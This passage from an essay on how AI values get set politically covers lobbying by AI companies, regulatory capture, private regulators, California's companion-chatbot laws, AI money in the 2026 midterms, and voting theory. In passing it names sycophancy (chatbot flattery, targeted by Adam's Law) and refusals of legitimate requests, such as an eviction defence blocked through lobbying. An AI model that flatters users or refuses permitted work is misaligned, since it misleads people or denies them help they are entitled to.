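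The 249 instances come from news coverage, so they cannot show how often capture occurs, and Birhane and colleagues state that they did not try to measure its extent. A company's deal with one official could appear in ten articles, while a successful private meeting might appear in none. Many of the instances would also fail Carpenter and Moss's test. A company that breaks copyright law has not changed the law, and the claim that regulation stifles innovation is sometimes true. The study is useful as a catalogue of methods to look for, but its counts fall well short of supporting its conclusion that the public should treat capture as an emergency.

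Some of the cases they cite are closer to real evidence. For example, they report that the drafters of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, working with industry participation, weakened it at each stage until its human rights protections became optional. Researchers can compare the successive drafts, but to establish capture they would still need to show that companies caused the changes and that the earlier drafts served the public better.

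US agencies usually publish a proposed rule and invite comments before they adopt it. Companies might capture an agency at this stage by overwhelming it with technical material that nobody else can match, a process that the legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls information capture. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for this process in 40 federal dockets related to AI, each a proposed rule or a request for information. They used a language model to extract the sources cited in 2,664 comments.

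Tran and colleagues found little sign that comments alone work this way. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society organisations supplied significantly more research and legal sources. This is better evidence than anecdotes because the researchers could have found the opposite. But it only covers what people submit, and a company with a good contact in the agency may not need to cite sources in its comments. Earlier research that Tran and colleagues review found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. In another study in their review, which covered 854 federal rules, agencies left the binding text unchanged in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment.

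The sample also provides little evidence about ordinary citizens. Tran and colleagues excluded 10,452 comments because they were less than two pages long or similarly brief, and individuals had written about 80% of these. The exclusion makes sense in a study of citations, but it leaves out anyone who wrote, for example, a single angry paragraph about chatbots that lecture their users.

Together, the three studies make it reasonable to believe that AI companies try hard to influence policy, and that anyone watching for capture should look for weak rules at least as carefully as for strict ones. None shows that companies have captured a regulator in Carpenter and Moss's sense.

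### What the companies have asked for

Public statements are another kind of evidence, since a company that wants regulation to keep out competitors must at some point ask for it. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that he favoured a new agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could withdraw licences. Critics saw an incumbent asking for protection. But Altman also said that he did not want to slow down smaller companies or open-source projects. A licence required only for the most capable models would first have burdened OpenAI and its largest competitors, and would have become a barrier to newcomers once they tried to build comparable models.

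In Europe, meanwhile, OpenAI sought lighter regulation. *Time* reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied EU officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk, a label that would have brought heavier legal duties. Under OpenAI's approach, businesses that used such a model for a risky purpose, such as hiring, would have carried more of the burden.

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required safety precautions from developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train, which exempted almost every start-up. OpenAI opposed it and argued that the federal government should make such rules. Anthropic asked for amendments, got some of them, and then told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it. OpenAI's opposition is hard to explain if large developers mainly wanted costly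 rules to keep competitors out. But the bill's threshold may have been too high to exclude many competitors, or OpenAI may have feared the liability more than it valued protection from competition.

The clearest request for a barrier came in March 2025, when OpenAI, in a letter cited by Dickinson, described the Chinese developer DeepSeek as "state-controlled" and recommended that the US government ban its models. A ban would have burdened both DeepSeek, which gives its models away, and the Americans who use them. OpenAI's security concerns may have been sincere and correct, but a regulator would still have had good reason to seek advice from someone who did not compete with DeepSeek.

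In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed another California bill, SB 53, which became law that month. Its main duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply to large developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Anthropic already published such a plan, so the law required relatively little of it. Dickinson argues that dominant firms often promote their own internal practices as industry standards, knowing that others will struggle to comply. The revenue threshold weakens that explanation for Anthropic's endorsement, since it exempts the companies that would struggle most.

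On 9 September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Companies that already carry out the required tests would spend the least to comply with such rules, and those that have skipped them would spend the most. The effect on start-ups would depend on the threshold at which the rules apply. A national law could reduce OpenAI's regulatory burden if it replaced stricter state laws.

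Twenty days later OpenAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI agreed to the accord, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Breaking the accord is not illegal. It does not burden start-ups, so it is not a barrier to entry, and it burdens its signatories only lightly. Critics who fear weak regulation have more reason to worry, particularly if legislators treat the accord as a substitute for a law. To call that capture, these critics would have to show that legislators would otherwise have passed one.

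These positions do not fit a single strategy. The same company asked for strict rules and opposed them, and companies with similar interests disagreed about the same bill. A company's support for "regulation" therefore reveals very little without details of the threshold, the duties and which other laws would disappear.

Nearly all of these proposals concern safety, such as preventing cyberattacks or stopping models from helping with weapons. None would directly determine whether a chatbot writes a resident's essay in favour of a ban on tall buildings. Safety lobbying is therefore only indirect evidence of how companies would behave if a legislature set rules for political argument. Companies might care less about those rules, because changing a model's tone is cheaper than delaying its release, or more, because the rules would affect what customers notice every day.

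The two kinds of rule can also overlap. An agency that can stop a company from releasing a model has leverage over everything else the model does, including how it answers questions about the government. And a company that doesn't want a values rule to change its models can propose one they already follow. Suppose a regulator adopted the principle that models should withhold opinions on contested political questions by default. OpenAI and Anthropic already train their models to do roughly this, so they would hardly have to change. A competitor whose customers wanted a model with frank opinions would have to retrain it or leave the market. The rule would protect incumbents, even though it might sound impartial to most voters.

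### One regulator and many lobbies

Groups other than AI companies would also lobby an AI regulator. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a single national regulator would be a "chokepoint" for every group whose income AI threatens. He lists schools and universities, healthcare, financial services, lawyers and media companies, which are among the most powerful interests in American politics. Each could ask the regulator to slow AI down or make it less useful, for example by requiring a licensed professional to review any AI output that competes with the profession's work. Ball cites a Nevada bill as an example of such a rule.

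Rent-seeking means spending resources to gain income through political favour instead of by producing something of value. It can directly affect AI values, which include what a model refuses to do. If a lawyers' association persuades a regulator that chatbots should not draft eviction defences, a tenant who asks for one gets a refusal and may think it is meant to protect her.

Ball concedes that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for barriers against competition in recent decades, and adds that large firms have more often exploited existing rules than sought new ones. This counts against Dickinson's expectation that the largest platforms will turn public fear into protection for themselves, though OpenAI's letter about DeepSeek suggests that this restraint may not last. Ball's concession also shifts the public choice critique away from capture by AI companies. On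 his account, the main danger of a central regulator may be that professions and older industries capture it at the expense of AI companies and their customers.

Lawyers can lobby a legislature too, and Ball accepts that these pressures will arise under any approach. He would rather have elected politicians face such conflicts openly than hand them to an agency that presents its decisions as technical. That seems right for a dispute over legal advice, which is about whose interests should count. But legislators know less than agencies about how models work, and they may let lobbyists draft the details, as Californian legislators partly did with privacy. A central regulator might also resist some lobbies because so many of them want different things.

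### Regulators that compete

If the problem is one agency's monopoly on regulation, one solution is to have several regulators. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose that governments license private regulators, either companies or non-profits, and require AI developers to hire one. Gillian Hadfield is a scholar of law and economics, and Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which such regulators would oversee.

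In Hadfield and Clark's scheme, the government sets the outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Each private regulator works out how to achieve it, using written rules, audits or software that monitors the developer's systems. Developers can switch regulators, so the regulators compete on cost and efficiency. The government tests whether each regulator achieves the required outcome and can suspend or revoke its licence, which is meant to stop regulators from competing by being lenient. For biological weapons, Hadfield and Clark suggest that an expert group should license firms to test models by trying to make them give dangerous help. The group would also judge whether the firms' methods justify high confidence that a model won't give such help.

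Ball's version is voluntary. A developer that opts in must meet a private regulator's standards and pass a yearly audit. In return, people harmed by someone else's misuse of its model cannot sue the developer under tort law, the law of compensation for injuries and damage, unless the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If the government revokes a private regulator's licence, every developer under that regulator loses this protection. Ball intends this to stop developers from choosing the most lenient regulator, since a disaster involving one developer could leave all the others open to lawsuits.

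California's Senate Bill 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, followed a similar plan. It proposed that the state's attorney general designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models, and that developers could use certification as a defence if someone sued them over an injury or property damage. Applicants for designation would have to explain how they would reduce several serious risks, including cyberattacks, weapons and "malign persuasion". Under such a law, a private certifier could have to decide when persuasion becomes malign, and the safety bill would then affect AI values too.

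The two proposals differ on how far private regulators should go in this direction. Ball limits his regulators to physical injury and loss of property, and he would forbid the authorising body to consider anything else unless legislators added matching legal protections. Hadfield and Clark argue that many choices about AI are choices between values, which companies should not make without democratic oversight. They would have independent firms that answer to governments do some of the work of testing models and training them on human feedback. The people who grade a model's answers, and so help set its values, would then work partly towards outcomes chosen by officials.

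### How a private regulator could fail

Under either plan, the companies choose and pay the regulators that oversee them. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that private regulators might help their clients cheat on the government's goals to win business. They point to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, whose customers included the banks that created the securities they rated. They also cite the US aviation regulator's weak oversight of the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed after the regulator had delegated much of the safety work to Boeing.

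Hadfield and Clark argue that governments would find it easier to oversee five or ten private regulators than 1,000 AI companies, and that regulators would have a reason to expose competitors who cheat. This is plausible for AI in hiring or banking, where there are many companies to regulate. With 1,000 companies and ten regulators, each regulator has 100 clients on average and can lose an uncooperative one without going out of business. The most advanced general-purpose models come from a much smaller group of developers. If five developers share five regulators, each regulator has one client, and a regulator that says no to that client may go out of business. Hadfield and Clark accept that competition could fail in a field with only two or three developers.

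Ball's threat of shared punishment helps if developers believe it. If a lenient regulator saved a developer $20 million a year and losing legal protection would cost it $500 million, choosing that regulator would pay if the chance of revocation was below 4% a year. Officials may also hesitate to revoke a licence that covers several of the country's largest AI companies, since doing so would punish careful developers along with the careless one. A lenient regulator may therefore become harder to close as more developers choose it.

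Staff are another weak point, because the people who understand advanced models have often worked for the companies that make them, and some still own shares. Ball suggests requiring staff to sell those shares, keeping recent industry employees off the boards and capping the proportion of staff with industry experience. These rules are sensible, but a strict cap would exclude some of the people best able to notice a misleading test result.

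AI values pose a further difficulty because someone has to define the outcome. Accident rates are fairly easy to count, but a government that wanted chatbots to be fair on political questions would need a measure of fairness. China offers an example of what such a measure might look like, though not a democratic one. Its rules for generative AI require services to adhere to "core socialist values". Hadfield and Clark describe how a standards body turned the rules into tests. Developers must keep at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and 500 that it should not, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and at most 5% of the second.

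A democracy could use the same method for the opposite purpose, for instance by requiring models to answer at least 95% of lawful requests for political essays. Competing regulators could then look for the cheapest way to reach the target. But they would all use the same lists of questions, so competition would not correct a biased list. An AI company, a party, a church or a lawyers' association that wanted to influence the outcome could lobby the officials who write the questions rather than the regulators.

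## When do organised groups prevail over the general public?

A lawyers' association that wants chatbots to stop drafting eviction defences can hire a lobbyist. Tenants far outnumber lawyers but almost never hire one. This is partly due to rational ignorance, since most tenants would never hear about the proposal. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Olson gave another reason, which applies even to people who know exactly how a rule would harm them.

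### Five companies against 250 million people

Suppose a rule would give five AI companies $1 billion to share equally and would cost 250 million people $4 each. A lobbying campaign for the rule costs $20 million and raises its chance of passing by 20 percentage points. The campaign is worth $200 million to the companies as a group and $40 million to each, so any one of them would profit even if it paid for the whole campaign.

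The public could fund an equally strong campaign against the rule for 8 cents each, and each person could expect to save 80 cents. But someone who sends 8 cents pays for only one 250-millionth of the campaign, a share worth about three ten-millionths of a cent to her. She also benefits from everyone else's 8 cents whether or not she sends her own. If people think only of their own money, nobody pays and the companies face no opposition.

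In general, a member of a group will pay for a campaign alone if F × V > C, where V is the campaign's value to the whole group, F is the member's share of that value and C is the cost. Five equal companies pass this test. If there were fifty, each would expect to gain only $4 million, which is less than the campaign's cost, so they would need an association that could make them all contribute.

Olson noticed that many large groups have associations that lobby for them because members get something that outsiders cannot. A doctor may join a medical association for its journal or its insurance, and the association can spend part of her fee on lobbying. Licensed professions had these associations long before chatbots existed, but chatbot users have nothing similar. Olson accepted that his theory explained philanthropic and religious lobbies less well, because their supporters often want nothing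 for themselves.

The rule in the example only moves money, because the companies gain what the public loses. In a 1983 article on pressure groups, the economist Gary Becker argued that opposition grows when a policy also wastes money. Suppose the rule makes chatbots less useful, which raises everyone else's losses to $3 billion, while the companies still gain $1 billion. The public now has three times as much reason to fight the rule, though the companies have no more reason to defend it. Becker concluded that competition between groups tends to favour policies that waste less.

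His argument works only if some of the losers can organise. If the $3 billion falls evenly on the public, each person loses $12, which is still too little for anyone to hire a lobbyist. But if 1,000 large businesses that use chatbots bear $1 billion of it, each loses $1 million, and some of them will lobby. The public may then benefit from a campaign it did not pay for.

Organised groups can also get help from people with moral aims, as Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the US Federal Trade Commission, described in 1983. Baptists in the American South supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained from the same laws because their legal competitors had to close for the day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws, and the bootleggers had a financial reason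 to want them kept. Yandle expected rules with both kinds of supporter to last. The Baptists can still be sincere and the rule can still be good, since closing shops may reduce drunkenness. But the details of such rules deserve attention, because bootleggers want a ban on selling alcohol and would lose from an effective ban on drinking it.

### Who wants a say in how models behave

AI developers want rules that are cheap to follow, and their investors want nothing to slow the companies' growth. Licensed professions want some kinds of work reserved for their members. In October 2025, the Office of the Governor of California (2025) announced several bills, including AB 489, on AI and deceptive use of health professionals' titles. A rule like this can protect patients who might mistake a chatbot for a nurse, as well as nurses who would otherwise face a cheap competitor.

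Copyright holders want to control how their work is used in training, and don't want models to reproduce it. AB 412, a California bill that would have required developers to disclose more about copyrighted material, stalled in 2025. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had opposed it. In *California A.B. 412 Stalls Out*, written for the foundation, Mullin (2025) called the delay a victory and the bill a threat to small developers.

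Child-safety groups seek limits on sexual or manipulative conversation. Some religious organisations share that aim and may also care how a model discusses their faith. Civil-rights organisations look for discrimination in how models treat people, and safety advocates want models to refuse to help with weapons. Adults who just want a chatbot to answer their questions have few organised allies, although digital-rights groups and developers sometimes argue for the same thing.

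### Chatbots for children in California

Several of these groups came into conflict over companion chatbots, which companies market as friends, romantic partners or emotional support. In 2025 Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns on children and technology, sponsored a bill to restrict them. According to the summary in the California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), the bill would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or have sexually explicit conversations. Senators narrowed the bill by removing provisions that drew opposition, but Governor Gavin Newsom still vetoed it that October. Common Sense's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* blamed technology lobbyists for the defeat. Newsom did sign a milder bill that required a procedure for users with suicidal thoughts and a reminder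 every three hours that the user was talking to AI.

Californians can bypass the legislature by collecting enough signatures to put a measure on the ballot. Common Sense proposed one with new bans on what children could use. In December 2025 OpenAI proposed a competing measure that largely repeated the law Newsom had just signed (Jefferson Public Radio, *OpenAI, childrens’ advocates join forces on California initiative to protect kids*, 2026). Under both proposals, the measure with more "yes" votes would prevail. Critics accused OpenAI of trying to block stronger protections, which the voting rule could allow. If 55% of voters supported Common Sense's measure and 60% supported OpenAI's, OpenAI's would become law even though a majority had voted for the stronger one.

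The two sponsors merged their measures in January 2026, so voters never had to choose between them. The joint version required companies to estimate users' ages, apply protective settings to minors and submit to independent audits. It also barred chatbots from simulating romance with children or encouraging them to withdraw from family and friends. The merged measure went well beyond OpenAI's December proposal, but Common Sense gave up its plan to keep minors away from chatbots capable of erotic conversation, as well as its provision for private lawsuits. The state's attorney general would enforce the measure instead, according to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026).

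Other child-safety advocates were angry that Common Sense had negotiated alone. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* reports that John Bennett of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy said the measure defined harm too narrowly and warned that changing it later would take a two-thirds vote of the legislature. In March the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) joined a coalition that asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure, partly because it limited families' ability to sue. These objections fit Olson's theory only loosely. Advocates had organised on behalf of a large public, but a company could still make a deal with one of them and exclude the rest.

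The campaign for the joint measure looked more like Yandle's Baptists and bootleggers. The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition asked child-safety organisations for support without mentioning that OpenAI was funding it. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*, citing the *San Francisco Standard*, describes supporters who had not known about the funding. Gizmodo adds that Altman also heads a company that provides age verification, but offers no evidence that this influenced OpenAI. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI preferred a moderate law it had helped write to a strict one, and wanted child-safety groups to endorse it. The plan depended on those groups not asking who was paying, whereas Yandle's bootleggers never needed the Baptists' cooperation.

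Direct votes can help the public get around lobbyists, but only if someone can afford to collect the signatures. Alexander Oldham, a Californian with no campaign experience, proposed two ballot measures that would have created state watchdogs for AI companies. SFist's *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure from OpenAI* (2026) reports that qualifying for the ballot takes hundreds of thousands of signatures and typically costs millions of dollars. OpenAI discovered that Oldham's stepsister was a senior employee at Anthropic and asked a state agency to investigate his connections. Oldham said he had acted alone and withdrew the measures, citing "threats and intimidation". Anthropic had also opposed them. OpenAI had some reason to suspect a competitor, since companies do fund campaigns under other names, but a person acting without a company's backing may be unable to afford a dispute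 with OpenAI.

The contest then returned to the legislature, where Senator Steve Padilla had introduced a new bill, SB 1119. Business groups preferred this venue. The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), a letter opposing the bill unless it was amended, praised the legislature as a place where all stakeholders could "have a seat at the table". The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* also lists a children's organisation, the Children's Advocacy Institute, among the opponents, so the dispute was not simply between industry and children. The Senate still passed the bill 39 to 0, according to the California Assembly Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026).

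Newsom signed Adam's Law on 10 September 2026. Legislators named it after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 and whose parents sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's part in his death. The law limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires operators to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). Companies can also be liable if they do not take reasonable measures against outputs such as romantic roleplay and "excessive praise or flattery". The latter is close to sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. California has therefore begun to set AI values by statute, at least for children.

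AI companies had a large part in negotiating California's "Adam's Law" on chatbots. An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved". Anthropic, which does not allow users under 18, negotiated an exemption. This seems reasonable if children stay away, but less so if they lie about their age. OpenAI helped to shape the final bill and endorsed it.

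It is hard to say who won. The law demands much more than OpenAI's December proposal did. It also covers more kinds of behaviour than the bill Newsom vetoed, but it only requires companies to take reasonable measures, whereas the bill would have made them withdraw any chatbot that could foreseeably do harm. Going by Olson's example, the public should have gained less. But parents who fear for a child have far more than $4 at stake, Common Sense already existed, and the Raine case had drawn attention to the issue. The public may instead overlook the law's costs. An adult whom an age-estimation system mistakes for a 16-year-old will have to prove her age or accept a more restricted chatbot. She loses only a few minutes, which is too little to make her join a campaign.

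### AI money in the 2026 midterms

The US congressional elections of November 2026 are a second test, because two groups of AI donors spent heavily on opposite sides. Both used super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections but cannot give money to candidates. Leading the Future, whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted light federal regulation. Public First, whose backers include Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted stricter rules.

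Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count, and 10 of the 17 congressional candidates it supported (59%) won, according to NDTV Profit. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates (85%) won, with two races still undecided when the report appeared.

Those percentages are very weak evidence of influence, because many of Leading the Future's candidates were running in safe seats. A group that backed 40 candidates with a 95% chance of winning each and 8 with a 50% chance each could expect 42 winners even if it spent nothing. To measure influence, an analyst would have to estimate how each race would have gone without the money, then check whether the winners voted differently because of it.

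Most of Leading the Future's candidates in competitive races lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, which draws on reporting by *WIRED*. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. This is compatible with 41 wins out of 48 only if Stan is counting a narrower group of candidates, probably those the super PACs supported in the general election.

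*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of federal election filings for the Intercept, found that the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, in which parties choose their candidates. Leading the Future accounted for $27.4 million, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which would leave about $23 million for Public First. The larger published totals cover the whole election and may include transfers to other committees, such as the $3 million that Public First sent to one supporting Scott Wiener in California.

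Leading the Future announced $140 million in commitments, and later said it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. HR NEWS (2026) points out in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* that the filing from the group's main committee showed only $50.3 million. The group also has several other committees and a nonprofit arm, which may explain much of the gap.

Leading the Future's largest general election effort was in support of Senator Darline Graham in South Carolina. Reported spending ranges from over $2 million, which covers only the group's Republican committee, to $4.8 million, which includes Building the Future, a newer super PAC linked to it. Graham lost in a state that Donald Trump had carried by 18 points.

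The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law and ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, according to NDTV Profit. Sledge, working from filings, puts the two networks' combined spending at $21.3 million. Bores lost in June although the side supporting him spent nearly twice as much, so money evidently did not decide the race by itself. Negative advertising may have been more effective per dollar, or Bores might have lost anyway, but one primary is too little evidence to tell.

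Afterwards both networks became more cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Brockman cancelled a planned $25 million donation after protests from OpenAI employees, and Ron Conway, Leading the Future's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. Olson's theory treats a company as a single member with one interest, but a company's staff can make it harder for the company to lobby.

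### Would legislators be afraid?

Leading the Future could have gained what it wanted even if it had lost every competitive race. Sledge traces its approach to Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that raised a huge fund and used it to punish candidates who favoured regulation. If the threat of such spending works, the committee rarely has to carry it out. Suppose a legislator expects to gain 1 percentage point of support by sponsoring an AI bill, but sees a 10% chance of provoking a campaign that reduces her support by 15 points. Her expected loss of 1.5 points exceeds the gain, so she may drop the bill. Election filings would then show no spending against her, and the committee's win rate would not reflect its influence on her decision.

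Researchers could test whether Bores's defeat frightened other legislators by comparing those about to retire with those seeking re-election. A super PAC can do little to a politician who isn't running again, so if the defeat did frighten them, willingness to sponsor AI bills should have fallen more after June among those seeking re-election. Weaker wording and withdrawn amendments would also be evidence.

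So far, the evidence on whether AI money influences legislators is mostly opinion. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, told *WIRED* that Leading the Future had tried to "intimidate" lawmakers. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective expected members of Congress to be more afraid of voters than of AI money. Both want more regulation, and neither statement measures what legislators did. Some politicians were not deterred. Voters elected Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who had written major AI laws in California and Colorado. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida, but he came out in favour of state AI regulation that its donors opposed.

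A lobby also needs less influence to stop a law than to pass one. A federal bill must pass the House and the Senate, where it usually needs 60 votes, and avoid a veto. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington and found that the side with more resources had only a small advantage and that existing policy usually survived. The difficulty of changing policy helps anyone who wants no federal AI law. It only partly helps Leading the Future, which wants Congress to replace differing state laws with a single national framework, because opponents can block that bill just as easily.

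In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said that AI would harm society more than it would help, NDTV Profit reports. The Daily Caller article cites exit polling in which 56% called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor in their decisions. Before the election, however, HR NEWS reported that voters did not rank AI high among the issues that decided their votes. Both can be true, since people may call an issue important when a pollster names it but not think of it first. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes part of the Democrats' success to anger about data centres. But *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) also describes a strong national swing to the party, so Democrats might have won many of the same seats if nobody had mentioned AI.

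Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres, but a legislator can learn little from this opposition about which values voters want AI to have, since a voter may object only because of her electricity bill.

### What limits organised groups

One answer to Olson is that lobbies may oppose each other, as the Public First and Leading the Future networks did on safety testing and state laws. Becker's model predicts this, because a group's influence in the model depends on its pressure relative to that of its opponents. But AI wealth funded much of both campaigns, and NDTV Profit describes both networks as "unabashed promoters of AI". If every large developer wanted protection from copyright lawsuits, competition between developers would not help novelists. Opposed lobbying is also expensive, since the two networks report spending at least $117 million in total. To the extent that their efforts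 cancelled out, the spending did little for voters beyond showing them more advertisements.

Large groups can also win without matching their opponents' budgets. The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) that a law can benefit a scattered public at an industry's expense if someone skilled takes up the cause, often after a scandal. Jim Steyer, the founder of Common Sense, is close to Wilson's description. Pepper Culpepper, in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), found that business does best on issues that few voters follow and loses much of its advantage once they take notice. Adam's Law fits this pattern. A senator who voted against it would have had to explain the vote to parents, a pressure that is missing from Olson's example. Public attention does not always lead to good policy, though, because a shocking case can lead legislators to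 copy a remedy that does not suit most users.

Lobbyists also give legislators information they need. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued in a 2006 article that lobbying mostly works as a subsidy, with groups giving sympathetic legislators the research and drafting help they lack. OpenAI described its role in the California talks as education. It said that ChatGPT, unlike social media, has no endless scroll of posts, and that most teenagers in its data used ChatGPT for specific projects. If that is accurate, a rule copied from social media law might have done little good. But OpenAI owned the data and could choose what to show.

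Legislators can check such claims by asking a competitor, and a lobbyist caught lying may lose their trust. With five large companies in the discussions, a false statement about how chatbots work would probably have been corrected quickly, though one that suited all five might have gone unchallenged. The law's wording leaves room for more claims of that kind, because someone still has to decide how much flattery is excessive and which measures against it are reasonable. Company lawyers will argue over those questions in detail, probably after most parents have stopped following the subject.

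## What happens to unpopular views when a majority sets an AI's values?

Ignorance, capture and lobbying can each keep a majority from getting the AI values it wants, but John Stuart Mill worried about majorities that do get their way. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that a government has no right to silence an opinion, even if the public wants it to. The opinion may be true, or it may contain part of the truth that the accepted view lacks. Even if it is false, people who never have to answer it tend to forget the reasons for their own beliefs.

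Suppose a user wants help arguing that the state should ban eating meat, a view that most people around her think absurd. Majoritarian pressure, the push through votes or elected officials to make AI models reflect majority opinion, could make that help harder to get. She would lose only a writing assistant and keep her right to speak, but Mill would still have worried, because he feared social disapproval as well as censorship by law. His criticism also applies to a company that drops a view to please its customers. He also noted that "the will of the people" means in practice the will of the majority, or of whoever is accepted as the majority.

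### How many people should have to agree?

One way to decide how much power a majority should have is to use Buchanan and Tullock's model, which chooses the number of people who must agree, K, to minimise the expected cost of unwelcome decisions, E(K), plus the cost of reaching agreement, D(K). *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, the chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* that sets out the model, explains why D(K) becomes so large as K rises. The group can replace a member who demands too much while K is small, but it can replace nobody near unanimity, so each holdout can try to claim the whole benefit for himself.

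Suppose 100 people need a procedure for deciding whether chatbots may write one-sided essays on moral questions such as eating meat. If K of them must agree to a decision, each person expects to lose E(K) = 80 − 0.8K dollars from decisions they dislike and D(K) = K²/200 dollars from the effort of reaching agreement.

| People who must agree (K) | Unwelcome decisions | Reaching agreement | Total |
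|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $40 | $12.50 | $52.50 |
| 60 | $32 | $18 | $50 |
| 80 | $16 | $32 | $48 |
| 100 | $0 | $50 | $50 |

The total is lowest at K = 80, where one more signature would save 80 cents of the first cost and add about 80 cents of the second. Suppose that if users choose for themselves, each person suffers $49 of harm from other people's essays. A group that needs 80 votes should then make a rule, because its total cost of $48 is less than $49, but a group that needs only a simple majority should let users choose. Whether politics beats private choice therefore depends partly on the voting rule, and critics of "democracy" who don't specify one omit an important part of the comparison.

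For a less sensitive matter, such as how often a chatbot reminds people that it is a machine, the first cost might be only 50 − 0.5K dollars. The best K is then 50. Buchanan and Tullock likewise expected people to want stricter rules where a decision could take away established rights. Their example was zoning, where changing the permitted use of one plot may need near-consensus among neighbouring owners. They saw nothing special about a simple majority, and thought 51% was not much better than 49%.

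The political scientist Douglas Rae argued in 1969 against requiring more than a simple majority. A person can lose because the group adopts a rule she opposes or because it fails to adopt one she wants. If both losses are equally likely and equally bad, a simple majority gives her the best chance of getting her way. So the case for a supermajority depends on whether losing access to an argument is worse than living with other people's access to it. Mill's reasons for protecting free discussion suggest that it usually is, but someone who thinks AI persuasion is dangerous could reasonably disagree.

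The model also assumes that people choose the voting rule before they know which side of a dispute they will be on. This is plausible for most future disputes about chatbots, but much less so for a religious minority that already knows it will lose votes on blasphemy. Buchanan and Tullock conceded that their analysis has little relevance to a society divided into lasting blocs if one bloc has a clear advantage when the society chooses its rules.

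They also thought people could accept a lower K if laws treated everyone alike. A law requiring a counterargument in every political essay is safer for minorities than one that requires it only in essays against eating meat, because the majority has to follow it too.

### Adding up the graders' opinions

A company that trains a model on human ratings has to combine conflicting judgements, even if it holds no public vote. Abhilash Mishra argued in *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) that two famous theorems limit how democratic this process can be.

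The economist Kenneth Arrow proved the first in 1951. Suppose each grader ranks three or more possible answers, and a rule turns any set of individual rankings into one collective ranking. Arrow wanted the rule to meet four conditions:

- If everyone prefers one answer to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two answers depends only on how people rank those two.
- If the group prefers the first answer to the second and the second to the third, it prefers the first to the third.
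- No single person's preferences always prevail.

He proved that no rule can meet all four. Mishra gives an example with three blocs of graders. We can apply his percentages to a resident's request for an essay in favour of banning tall buildings.

| Share of graders | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Frank essay | Hedged essay | Refusal |
| 45% | Hedged essay | Refusal | Frank essay |
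| 25% | Refusal | Frank essay | Hedged essay |

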